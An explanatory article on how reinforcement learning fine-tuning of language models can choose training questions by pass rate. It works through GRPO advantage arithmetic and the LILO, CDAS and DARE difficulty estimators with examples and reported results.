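# Difficulty-aware sampling and weakness diagnosis in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language and vision models

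## How reinforcement learning fine-tuning learns from repeated attempts

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training language models and vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It follows training on a large body of text and, usually, on worked examples. The model attempts each question in a training pool several times, a program scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. The model in its current state of training is called the *policy*, and each complete answer it generates is a *rollout*. The scoring program is a *verifier*, which may compare a final number with an answer key or run submitted code against tests. Training on such checkable rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

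The usual baseline is uniform sampling, in which every question in the pool has the same chance of being drawn. But the scores from repeated attempts also measure how well the policy does on each question. Difficulty-aware sampling uses these measurements to choose or weight the next training questions. Weakness diagnosis uses them to find topics or skills on which the policy keeps failing, and then collects or writes new questions in those areas. Researchers disagree on how much either method improves on uniform sampling, and part of the disagreement comes from the arithmetic of a single training step.

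### One training step

Most of the work on this subject builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. One step runs like this:

1. The trainer draws a batch of questions from the pool.
2. A frozen copy of the current policy generates G rollouts for each question. Generation involves chance, so the rollouts differ. The G rollouts for one question make up a *group*.
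3. The verifier gives every rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
4. Within each group, the trainer converts rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than the others in its group.
5. The optimiser updates the policy. Tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds text) become more probable if they come from a rollout with a positive advantage, and less probable if the advantage is negative. The next step then starts with fresh rollouts from the updated policy.

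Shao and colleagues drew from a pool of about 144,000 maths questions, generated 64 rollouts per question, and made one update per round of generation. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the GSM8K benchmark of school word problems. They scored the rollouts with a reward model, which is a trained neural network. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier and keeps the rest of the step.

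The objective multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the frozen copy. To keep the update in step 5 small, the objective clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, can also limit the update by keeping the policy close to a reference model. Many recent runs omit this penalty, and its weight is zero by default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, an open-source implementation.

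Step 4 sets GRPO apart from its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Computing an advantage requires a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy normally does on the question. PPO trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, that average is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepted, which is the question's *pass rate*, p. So every GRPO step also measures, without extra computation, how hard each sampled question currently is for the policy. Most of the studies below define difficulty as one minus the pass rate.

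### A group of eight

Write r_i for the reward of rollout i, r̄ for the group's mean reward and s for the standard deviation of its rewards. The advantage is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

In a group of eight rollouts, two of which are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25² = 1.5. Dividing by seven and taking the square root gives the sample standard deviation, s ≈ 0.463, which *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) uses. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.463 ≈ +1.62, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.463 ≈ −0.54. Two times 1.62 equals six times 0.54, so the advantages sum to zero, as they must in any group.

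Every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, its correct lines also get −0.54, and this can average out only over many groups. A rare success gets a large advantage. When one rollout in eight is correct, it gets +2.47 and the seven failures get −0.35 each.

If all eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 1 and every deviation is 0. The standard deviation is then also 0, so dividing a deviation by it gives 0/0, and implementations set the advantages to zero. The advantages are also zero when all eight rollouts are wrong. Either case is called a *zero-variance group*. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) shows that the reward-driven part of the objective is then zero and has zero gradient whatever the parameters, so only the KL penalty still acts, if the run has one. The policy therefore learns nothing from the rewards of these eight solutions, though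 each may be thousands of tokens long.

Zero-variance questions can still affect training when a trainer makes several update passes over one batch of rollouts. After the first pass, the mixed groups have moved the policy, so a penalty that ties it to the snapshot that generated the rollouts can pull it back on the zero-variance questions too. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) treats this pull as a useful anchor and a reason not to mask out zero-variance groups. The pull steadies the policy but carries no information about which answers are good.

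Other trainers discard groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. The training run for the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) removes these groups and refills the batch to keep its size constant. Every group in the batch then contributes to the update, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute.

### How often a group comes out empty

If the policy solves a question with probability p, independently on each attempt, then all G rollouts pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the group's rewards have zero variance with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

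| Pass rate p | Chance of a zero-variance group, G = 8 | Same, G = 64 | Reward variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | below 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.10 | below 0.001 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a model's chance of answering a question correctly is p = 0.02, a group of eight attempts is mixed, with both right and wrong answers, about one time in seven. The trainer therefore uses about 54 rollouts for each group that provides any signal. A group of 64 is mixed 73% of the time but takes eight times as many rollouts. At p = 0, no group size helps. Real pools hold many questions with p near 0 or 1. On one maths pool, Koyluoglu found that an untrained model got 51.4% of the questions either all right or all wrong in eight tries.

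One group of attempts gives limited information about how hard a question is. If the model's true pass rate on a question is 0.25, all eight attempts in a group will fail about one time in ten, and a sampler that relied on that group alone would wrongly treat the question as too hard to learn.

### Why one half is special

The table's last column is the variance of the reward, which is its average squared distance from the mean. The reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so the variance is highest when p is one half and falls equally on either side. GRPO learns from differences between outcomes, and a question that the policy solves half the time produces the most of them.

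Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, connects the pass rate directly to the update. If the advantage is r_i − r̄, with no division by s, the mean squared advantage of a group is exactly p(1 − p), where p is the group's observed pass rate. Dividing by s only scales the gradient within any one group, as Fatemi notes, but the scale differs between groups, which matters for a sampler. With the division, the mean squared advantage is 7/8 for every mixed group of eight, whether one rollout passed or four.

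The total of the absolute advantages still varies, and Koyluoglu proves that it is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)). The total peaks at a pass rate of one half with or without the division, but it falls off more steeply without it. In a group of eight, four passes give a total of 7.48 and one pass gives 4.95, or 66% as much. Without the division, the totals are 4 and 1.75, or 44% as much. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the extra weight on nearly-all-right and nearly-all-wrong questions among GRPO's biases. Olmo 3 leaves the division out, and Hugging Face makes it optional.

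Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions about the gradient itself. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) drops the clipping, approximates the group as two clusters, and finds the largest gradient at p = 0.5. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a gradient that scales with the standard deviation of the rewards. It therefore describes GRPO as a natural curriculum in which the policy changes mainly in response to questions at the edge of its ability, even under uniform sampling.

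GRPO already favours questions of medium difficulty, so a sampler can only help by wasting fewer rollouts and getting more signal into each step. More signal also makes each step larger. Fatemi found that training became less stable when prioritised sampling ran on off-the-shelf settings, and suggests a lower learning rate. Comparing prioritised and uniform sampling at the same learning rate therefore mixes the effect of question choice with the effect of step size.

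All of these results concern the size of the parameter update, and the variance formula does not measure what the policy learns from it. Success on a question at p = 0.5 may depend only on how the policy formats its answers, while a question at p = 0.02 may require the method that the trainer hopes to teach.

### What the log keeps

A *rollout log* is the stored record of the rollouts, their scores and the training step at which the policy made each one. *RL Training Outputs*, documentation from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a training service, describes one layout. Each iteration has a file with one line per rollout, which lists the iteration, the group, the rollout's position in the group, its reward and some step-by-step figures. Another file holds prompts, full responses and grading details, but by default it covers only four groups per iteration. Four groups are enough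 to monitor a run but far too few to diagnose why the policy fails at a subject such as geometry.

The service drops constant-reward groups before training, doesn't count them towards any iteration and records their tokens as discarded. These include the groups in which every attempt failed, which matter most for diagnosing persistent failure, so anyone planning such a diagnosis has to make sure that the log keeps them.

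Because each score is dated, the log shows how a question's pass rate changes over time. The date also matters because a pass rate from step 50 describes the policy at that step and becomes stale through *policy drift*, the change in the policy during training.

### Three places to act

A trainer can use such a record to change which questions it draws. *LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this once, before the main run. After a short warm-up, it scores each question by p(1 − p) and by how well its gradient agrees with those of the other questions, then keeps the highest-scoring ones. Training on 1,000 selected questions gave an average of 42.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for the full set of 17,000. Other methods reselect questions throughout training. Both approaches choose questions before generating answers, so they can save rollouts.

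It can also change **how much each rollout counts in the update**. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do this: deleting a rollout from the update and multiplying its loss by a weight. The size of a rollout's advantage can be used for either, as a cut-off or as a weight. Both happen after generation, so neither reduces the compute needed for it. Comparing them is complicated because deletion can reduce the number of tokens in the update, whereas the reweighting methods in DataFlex-RL keep the average weight at one.

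Finally, it can change **which new data people or models make**. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write new problems around the concepts behind persistent failures. This can help when the policy fails a question on every attempt (p = 0). Drawing that question more often or weighting it more heavily still gives a zero update, but a slightly easier new question on the same skill may produce a mixed group of successes and failures.

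### Difficulty is a number, weakness is a claim

Difficulty is specific to one question and one policy, and anyone with a verifier can estimate it. A *weakness* is a persistent failure by the policy on a question, a category or a skill, so identifying one requires a criterion. SwS counts a question as a weakness if its pass rate stays below 50% in every epoch (one full pass over the questions) and trends downward. For example, a question whose pass rate falls from 40% to 20% qualifies. If the policy fails a question on every attempt in every epoch, the question has the highest possible difficulty, but its trend is flat, so it does not qualify on a literal reading of the formula.

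Identifying which skills a policy lacks is more error-prone than measuring which questions it fails, because it requires knowing why each question is hard. Suppose the policy passes one attempt in eight on each of two geometry questions. A sampler can treat them the same, since it needs only the pass rates. But one question might require similar triangles, as do thirty others with low pass rates, while the other has a misprint in its answer key. New problems about similar triangles would be a sensible response to the first question but would not help with the second.

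### Older roots

Ordering training material by difficulty is a much older idea than GRPO. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) traces it at least to Elman's 1993 experiments, which taught a simple grammar to a small recurrent network. The paper defines a curriculum as a series of reweightings of the training set that starts with easy examples and grows more diverse until it reaches the full set. Later authors use the word more loosely, for any rule that changes the mix or difficulty of the questions during training. In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Over 20 random seeds, it generalised best when it trained on the easy shapes for the first half of the permitted training time. A network that trained on both sets together from the start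 did worse, so the extra examples alone do not explain the gain.

Later evidence for ordering examples by difficulty was weaker. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers and found that easy-first, hard-first and random orderings performed almost equally well at normal training lengths. Easy-first ordering did help when training was short or the labels were noisy. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning often resembles these exceptions, since a run may visit each question only once or not at all, but image classification differs so much from GRPO that the comparison is weak evidence.

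*Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) is the precedent from within reinforcement learning. It trained agents to play Atari games from a store of past transitions, each a single move and its result. The agent replayed a transition more often the more surprising it was, measured by the gap between the agent's predicted value and its updated estimate. This beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. The paper also reports that low priorities go stale because the agent refreshes a priority only when it replays the transition, that noisy rewards inflate priorities, and that a small set of transitions can crowd out the rest and lead to over-fitting. Its remedies were to draw transitions at random in proportion to priority, keep every transition's chance above zero, give often-drawn transitions less weight in the update, and cut the step size to a quarter.

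GRPO keeps no store of old transitions, so Fatemi prioritises whole questions instead. Each question's priority is p(1 − p), where p is a running average of its pass rate. Solved and unsolved questions go into side pools for occasional retests, and one batch in eight is drawn without using the priorities. In a trial with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 1,000 maths problems, prioritised sampling scored higher than uniform sampling for almost all of the 250 steps, on both a 500-problem and a 30-problem test. Fatemi presents this as a proof of concept. Both runs used the same learning rate, so by Fatemi's own argument some of the lead may come from larger updates.

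## Preferring questions the model solves about half the time: LILO

Several groups began choosing training questions by pass rate in early 2025, and their rules treat hard questions very differently. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, trained a reasoning model on text and images and drew each question with a probability proportional to 1 − p, where p is the pass rate. Under this rule, a question that the policy solves one time in ten comes up nine times as often as one that it solves nine times in ten. Mastered questions are rarely drawn, so the trainer generates few rollouts for them. However, the rule wastes rollouts on questions at p = 0, which get the highest weight, twice that of a question at p = 0.5, even though their rollouts form only zero-variance groups.

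The ablation in the Kimi paper tests an easy-to-hard ordering rather than this rule, so the evidence for the rule comes from another paper. In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the MATH questions for 110 steps with several samplers and averaged accuracy over six maths benchmarks. Uniform sampling reached 44.1% and the Kimi rule 44.7%. They argue that preferring questions with low pass rates fills the batch with questions that produce no gradient.

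*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws questions uniformly and filters them afterwards. Its *dynamic sampling* generates 16 rollouts per question, discards every group that is all right or all wrong, and keeps drawing questions until the batch holds 512 mixed groups. Without this step, more and more groups came out all right as the model improved, so fewer questions contributed to each update and the gradient grew noisier. The paper trained Qwen2.5-32B and added its changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain in the series. That gain amounts to between two and three problems, though each score averages 32 passes over the test.

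Every group in a DAPO batch carries some signal, but the rollouts in the discarded groups go unused. Yu and colleagues report that total training time hardly changed, because the run needed fewer steps and a synchronous system has to wait for its longest answers anyway. Kong and colleagues scored 45.5% with dynamic sampling, higher than with the Kimi rule, but it took 2.33 times as long as their own sampler. The filter also treats all the groups that pass it alike. With 16 rollouts, a question at p = 0.1 yields a mixed group 81% of the time, and that group enters the batch alongside groups from questions at p = 0.5.

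### How LILO fills a batch

In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) do rank the mixed groups. They call p(1 − p) a question's *learnability*, and at every step they train on the candidates with the highest learnability. An early version, *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, came out in February 2025 with experiments on PPO and on VinePPO, a variant of PPO that drops the second network and evaluates a half-finished solution by generating many completions of it. The fuller paper, which adds GRPO, appeared at NeurIPS later that year.

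One step of LILO goes as follows:

1. Draw a pool of candidate questions at random, four times as many as the batch needs.
2. Generate eight attempts at each candidate and compute its pass rate.
3. Compute p(1 − p) for each candidate and sort.
4. Keep the top quarter and train on it.

In the PPO runs, each training batch had 64 questions with eight rollouts each. To fill a batch, LILO generated eight rollouts for each of 256 questions, trained on 512 of the 2,048 rollouts and discarded the other 1,536. It trains on the same rollouts it used to score the questions, so step 4 requires no further generation. VinePPO needs hundreds of rollouts per question to estimate the value of partial solutions, so the eight scoring rollouts add relatively little there.

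Eight attempts can produce only five scores (0, 0.109, 0.188, 0.234 and 0.25), so the ranking is coarse even without noise in the estimates. The ranking is also symmetric, so a question solved once in eight attempts ranks the same as one solved seven times, whereas the Kimi rule would draw the harder question seven times as often.

LILO scores questions with the current policy and discards the scores after each step. This avoids stale scores but requires computing new ones every time. Foster and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, taken from earlier work on simulated robots and similar tasks. They drew half of each batch from a stored set of high-scoring questions and half at random. The model over-fitted to the stored questions when they refreshed the set every 50, 10 or 5 steps, and the over-fitting stopped only when they refreshed it at every step.

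### The theorem

The case for p(1 − p) rests on two statements about one small update. Let J(θ) be the policy's expected reward on a question, given parameters θ. With right-or-wrong rewards this is simply p. If the trainer takes a step of size β along the gradient, then to a first approximation

J(θ_new) − J(θ) ≈ β ‖∇J(θ)‖²

so a longer gradient buys a bigger improvement. The theorem then limits how long the gradient can be. For an advantage of the form r − p, the reward minus its average,

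‖∇J(θ)‖² ≤ E[ ‖Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)‖² ] × p(1 − p)

Here ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in parameters that would most increase the probability of token a_t after the text s_t, and E is the average over the policy's own answers.

The gradient is an average over answers, where each answer contributes a vector that makes it more likely, multiplied by its advantage. The average can't be longer than the root mean square of the lengths of these products. If the length of an answer's vector is unrelated to its advantage, the mean square is the mean squared vector length times the mean squared advantage. The mean squared advantage is the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

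PPO and VinePPO give each token its own advantage, which is how much the token changed the estimated chance of success. That estimate starts at p and ends at 0 or 1. Its changes along the way are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the same total, p(1 − p).

The proof assumes that the reward arrives only at the end of the answer, as it does in RLVR, that the update is small, and that the overlap between the gradients of any two tokens is uncorrelated with the product of their advantages. For PPO and VinePPO the value estimates must also be roughly right, and the simple form of the bound requires token gradients of equal average size at every position. The theorem leaves out the clipping that all of these algorithms use, though Foster and colleagues expect a slightly modified version to hold with clipping. They checked the correlation assumptions on GSM8K and MATH, and every correlation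 they measured was within 0.05 of zero.

In GRPO's original form, dividing by the standard deviation evens out the mean squared advantage across mixed groups, so p drops out of the bound. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this and add that several attempts to replicate DeepSeek's R1-Zero model worked better without the division. They also measured the correlation between p(1 − p) and the squared length of the gradient. It was 0.71 on MATH and 0.38 on GSM8K for PPO, 0.42 and 0.17 for GRPO without the division, and 0.38 and 0.13 for GRPO with it. The last was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in gradient size, so on an easy dataset p(1 − p) is a weak guide even to the one quantity the theorem covers.

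### What the experiments found

Foster and colleagues used PPO and VinePPO to train Rho-Math-1B, a maths model with a billion parameters, on either MATH or GSM8K. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on ORZ57K, a mixed pool of 57,000 questions. Each baseline used the same algorithm with uniform sampling, and they did not change the libraries' other settings.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Final test accuracy, uniform | Final test accuracy, LILO | Reduction in steps |
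|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

The GRPO figures are averages over five test sets. LILO improved results on all of them except AIME, where the two runs scored about the same. The models trained on MATH also did slightly better with LILO on two datasets outside their training data. On college-level questions, VinePPO went from 26.9% to 28.8%. The results have no error bars because repeat runs cost too much. Gains of two or three points from single runs could partly be luck, though LILO did better in all five comparisons.

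The paper's headline claim of three times fewer training steps comes from the last column, which compares the step at which the baseline reached its best test accuracy with the step at which the LILO run reached the same accuracy. Only the VinePPO runs show a factor of three, and **the count leaves out the rollouts that LILO uses to score candidates**. With PPO and GRPO, each LILO step generates four times as many rollouts as a uniform step, so a 2.5-fold cut in steps still means 1.6 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. The same calculation gives 2.1 times as many for PPO on GSM8K and 2.7 times for GRPO. VinePPO keeps much more of its saving, because generation per step rose only from 1,500 to 1,550 seconds in the reported timings, with another 500 seconds for the update. On GSM8K, however, VinePPO solved nearly 95% of its training questions late in the run, and LILO needed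 a pool eight times the batch size to find enough questions that the model solved only some of the time.

LILO still reduced PPO's training time. A uniform step took 20 seconds for generation and 200 for updating, while a LILO step took 80 and 200. At those speeds, training with 2.5 times fewer steps takes about half as long. This saving depends on updates taking most of the time, as they did for a small model writing short answers. If generation took 90% of a uniform step, a LILO step would take 3.7 times as long, and the extra time spent on scoring would exceed the time saved by running fewer steps.

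Foster and colleagues also gave PPO as many rollouts as LILO generates, four times the usual number, and trained on all of them. They used more batches, more batches at a quarter of the learning rate, or larger batches. Some of these runs could rival PPO with LILO, but they were much slower because the update had to process every extra rollout. So training on the three quarters that LILO discards added little, which supports ranking by p(1 − p). But when training is limited mainly by the number of rollouts, LILO loses most of its advantage over plain PPO.

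The LILO paper also sketches a version without the extra generation. It makes two attempts at each candidate question, then repeatedly picks a question with probability proportional to its current p(1 − p) and makes two more attempts at it, until the ordinary budget runs out. The resulting batches had nearly as much reward variance as LILO's. As described, though, the procedure never returns to a question whose first two attempts are both right or both wrong, and this happens half the time for a question at exactly p = 0.5.

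### Large steps and lasting learning

The theorem sets only an upper limit on improvement, so the model can't learn much in one step from a question with very low variance, but it may not learn much from one at p = 0.5 either. The limit also applies only to improvement on the question being trained on. Li and colleagues show in *LearnAlign* that, to a first approximation, a small step on one question changes the loss on another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. The step does almost nothing for the second question if the gradients are at right angles, and harms it if they point in opposite directions. LearnAlign therefore scores gradient agreement as well as p(1 − p). Dropping p(1 − p) from the score lowered results by 1.6 to 1.9 points in four of five comparisons and did not lower them in the fifth, so variance seems useful as one part of the score.

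LILO's experiments also show that a strong training signal doesn't always improve general skill. On GSM8K, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%. LILO raised training accuracy faster, but at a given training accuracy, runs with and without it had roughly the same test accuracy. Foster and colleagues then used LILO to continue training Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, on its existing dataset. Many questions had high variance, but test accuracy barely moved. The paper suggests three possible explanations (the model is too small, it over-fits, or it forgets old questions while learning new ones) and doesn't decide between them.

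Training on some high-variance questions teaches the model nothing useful. Foster and colleagues give the example of a question that asks whether a coin just landed heads or tails. A policy that guesses is right half the time, so the question gets the maximum score of 0.25. If the answer key is fixed, the policy can improve only by memorising it. They also note that p(1 − p) doesn't measure whether a question is worth learning, such as whether it is relevant to the test.

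LILO never picks a question that the policy fails on every attempt. One of the paper's examples is a GSM8K question about a fruit salad with 102 pieces, in which the number of red grapes is seven more than three times the number of green grapes, and there are five fewer raspberries than green grapes. Solving it takes one linear equation. The policy's pass rate on it was 0 at the start of training, so its learnability was also 0, although setting up such an equation is the kind of skill that a maths model lacks at that stage. Skipping the question loses nothing in that step, since its gradient would be zero anyway. LILO has no memory, so the question gets eight new attempts whenever it appears in the candidate pool, and LILO can pick it once progress on other problems lets the policy solve it sometimes.

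Even after one success in eight attempts, a question scores 0.109, and LILO trains on it only if higher-scoring candidates don't fill the batch. DAPO's filter would keep that group of eight attempts immediately.

Ordinary maths pools contain questions that the model almost never solves. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) assembles a hard training set from MATH and DAPO's data by keeping the questions that the base model failed on all 512 attempts. Those failures put the model's success rate on each question below about 0.6%, so a group of eight attempts would contain a success at most about one time in twenty. A rule that only chooses among existing questions can do little to make such groups useful for training. *Frontier Learning* (2026) changes the questions instead. It uses programs that generate problems during training and searches their settings for problems that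 the current policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

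## Keeping difficulty estimates current as the model learns: DARE

LILO avoids stale difficulty scores by attempting every candidate question afresh, which takes many rollouts. Scores already in the rollout log need no new rollouts, but they go out of date as the policy changes, a problem called policy drift. For example, a policy that solved a question twice in eight attempts at step 20 may solve it seven times in eight by step 80. A sampler using the old score will keep putting that question in the batch. Pass rates can also fall. *MCPO* (2026) had Qwen3-8B-Base re-attempt questions one step after mastering them and found that a model can lose skills it acquired earlier in training.

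Old scores are noisy as well as stale. Averaging over more old attempts reduces the noise of a single group of eight, but it makes the scores more stale by including attempts from older policies. Re-scoring the whole pool at intervals helps only briefly because, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the policy keeps changing between refreshes.

### Averaging over the whole run: CDAS

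Kong and colleagues, who compared the Kimi rule with uniform sampling, designed their own sampler mainly to deal with noise. Plotting the pass rates of single questions through a GRPO run, they saw large jumps from one step to the next. Their method, Competence-Difficulty Alignment Sampling (CDAS), therefore scores a question on its whole history. Each time the policy attempts question x, CDAS computes

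d_n(x) = σ(C_{n−1} − D_{n−1}(x)) − s_n(x)

D_n(x) = the average of d over all visits to x so far

C_n = −(the average of D_n over all questions)

Here s_n(x) is the pass rate just measured, D(x) is the question's difficulty and C is the model's competence. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. The σ term is therefore an expected pass rate, calculated much as chess ratings predict the result of a game. When the model does worse than expected, d is positive.

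All values start at 0, so the first expected pass rate is 0.5. If the policy passes two of eight attempts, d = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which becomes the question's difficulty. Suppose competence has risen to 0.1 by the second visit, so the expected pass rate is σ(−0.15) ≈ 0.46. If the policy now passes six of eight attempts, d ≈ −0.29, and the difficulty drops to (0.25 − 0.29)/2 ≈ −0.02.

CDAS trains on the questions whose difficulty is closest to the model's current competence, taking half from above it and half from below. During the first pass over the data, it samples uniformly so every question has a measured difficulty before selection begins.

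After 110 steps, CDAS averaged 45.9% over the six benchmarks, 1.8 points above uniform sampling and 0.4 points above DAPO's much slower dynamic sampling. It had reached 44.5% by step 55. About two thirds of its gain over uniform sampling comes from two AIME tests with 60 problems in total. CDAS beat uniform sampling by only 0.2 points on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, and scored a point lower on GSM8K.

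One pair of questions shows why past results help in estimating difficulty. The policy passed all eight attempts at both on its last visit, but it had needed 25 visits to do so on the first question and six on the second. When Kong and colleagues ran 32 more attempts at each, the policy solved the first question 69% of the time and the second every time.

The weak point is that D gives every visit the same weight, so the estimate responds more slowly as the run goes on. On the 25th visit, the newest measurement counts for only one twenty-fifth. Also, once the values settle, the formulas give a perfectly matched question a pass rate of 0.5 − C rather than 0.5, and this rate falls as the model gets better at the pool. In the reported run, the batch reward nevertheless settled near 0.55, as one would expect if the difficulties lagged behind an improving policy.

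### Measuring the estimators

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, measured how far such estimates drift from the truth. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 35,512 maths questions and compared six ways of choosing them (CDAS was not among the six):

- Random selection ignores difficulty.
- Embedding similarity predicts a question's difficulty from similar questions that the current policy has just attempted.
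- Entropy takes the policy's average uncertainty about the next token, over the first 64 tokens of an answer, as a sign of difficulty.
- In self-judgement, the policy reads the question and states its own probability of solving it.
- Bayesian updating, the method of *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), keeps a count of successes and failures for each question, halves the old counts at each update, and draws a plausible pass rate from the resulting distribution.
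- The last failure rate takes the stored attempts at face value.

DARE borrows the embedding method that Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*. Every second step, the policy makes eight attempts at each of 256 randomly chosen reference questions to measure their difficulty. A small network turns every question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar questions. The predicted difficulty of any other question is a weighted average of the reference difficulties, with weights that grow exponentially with similarity. In one example, a question on inverse trigonometric functions resembles a reference question that the policy always fails, so its predicted difficulty is close to 1.

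The reference questions' scores are current because the policy has just attempted them. Predicted difficulty correlated with measured difficulty at 0.70 to 0.78. Sun and colleagues chose questions near a difficulty of 0.5 and also filled half of each batch with stored rollouts. Across six model-dataset pairings, with three runs each, they matched plain GRPO's 60-step accuracy in 23% to 62% less time. However, the method estimates difficulty only from a question's similarity to other questions, so it cannot distinguish a sound question from a near-copy with a wrong answer key.

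Zhou and colleagues tested difficulty estimators against fresh pass rates, which they measured by having the current policy attempt each question eight times. Two fresh measurements differed by about 0.17 on average. Most of that difference is chance, since two groups of eight attempts differ by 0.20 on average when the true pass rate is 0.5. Every existing estimator missed the fresh measurement by more than 0.25, or two rollouts in eight, and the errors began to grow after about 40 steps. Entropy and self-judgement also overestimated the difficulty of easy questions.

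### Re-weighting old attempts

DARE's own estimator keeps the old attempts but changes how much each one counts:

1. A buffer stores the most recent rollouts for each question. With each it keeps the reward r and the log-probability that the policy of the time gave to the whole answer.
2. The current policy computes its own log-probability for each stored answer. This takes one pass through the network per answer, where generation takes one per token.
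3. Each rollout k gets a weight w_k = exp(new log-probability − old log-probability). DARE first limits the difference to between −4 and 4, so weights lie between 0.018 and 54.6.
4. The estimated difficulty is d̂ = Σ w_k(1 − r_k) / Σ w_k, a weighted failure rate.
5. DARE checks how many rollouts effectively contribute, using (Σ w_k)² / Σ w_k². If the result is below 3, or if the question has no stored rollouts, it uses the embedding prediction instead.

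This is *importance sampling*, a standard way to learn about one distribution from samples of another. If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to generate an answer, that answer counts double. Dividing by the sum of the weights (self-normalisation) keeps the estimate between 0 and 1.

Take a question with three stored rollouts:

| Rollout | Reward | Old log-probability | New log-probability | Weight |
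|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −60.0 | −61.6 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | −45.0 | −45.7 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | −52.0 | −51.3 | 2.01 |

Two of the three rollouts failed, so the plain failure rate is 0.67. The weighted rate is (0.20 + 0.50) / (0.20 + 0.50 + 2.01) ≈ 0.26, so the question now looks fairly easy, because training has made the successful answer more likely and the failures less likely. But rollout C supplies most of the weight, so the check in step 5 gives 1.7 and DARE would discard this estimate. With three rollouts, the check reaches 3 only if all the weights are equal. With eight, it leaves more room for unequal weights, and Zhou and colleagues accepted the weighted estimate for 89% of the questions they tested.

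This method has trouble with long answers because small differences in log-probability add up across tokens. Answers in these experiments averaged about 600 tokens, so if the new policy gives each token a log-probability just 0.007 higher, the total difference is 4.2, which hits the limit. Limiting the weights keeps one rollout from dominating the estimate but also biases it. The paper proves a bound on the total error, but at the paper's settings the bound guarantees nothing at 95% confidence without more than 6,000 stored rollouts per question. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and rely on the check in step 5.

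If all eight stored attempts at a question failed, d̂ is 1 however they are weighted, even if the policy has since learned the missing method from other questions. DARE reassesses the question only when the weights become so unequal that it falls back on the embedding prediction.

*Kalman Meets Curriculum* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) deals with neglected questions more directly. It tracks each question's changing pass rate with a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy readings. The filter's uncertainty about every question grows after each training update, and grows more after a large one. The sampler ranks questions by their expected p(1 − p), given that uncertainty, so a question that once seemed too hard for the model gradually moves back up the ranking. On Qwen3-0.6B, the filter's average error was about 0.15, compared with about 0.40 for Bayesian updating.

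### The Beta sampling rule

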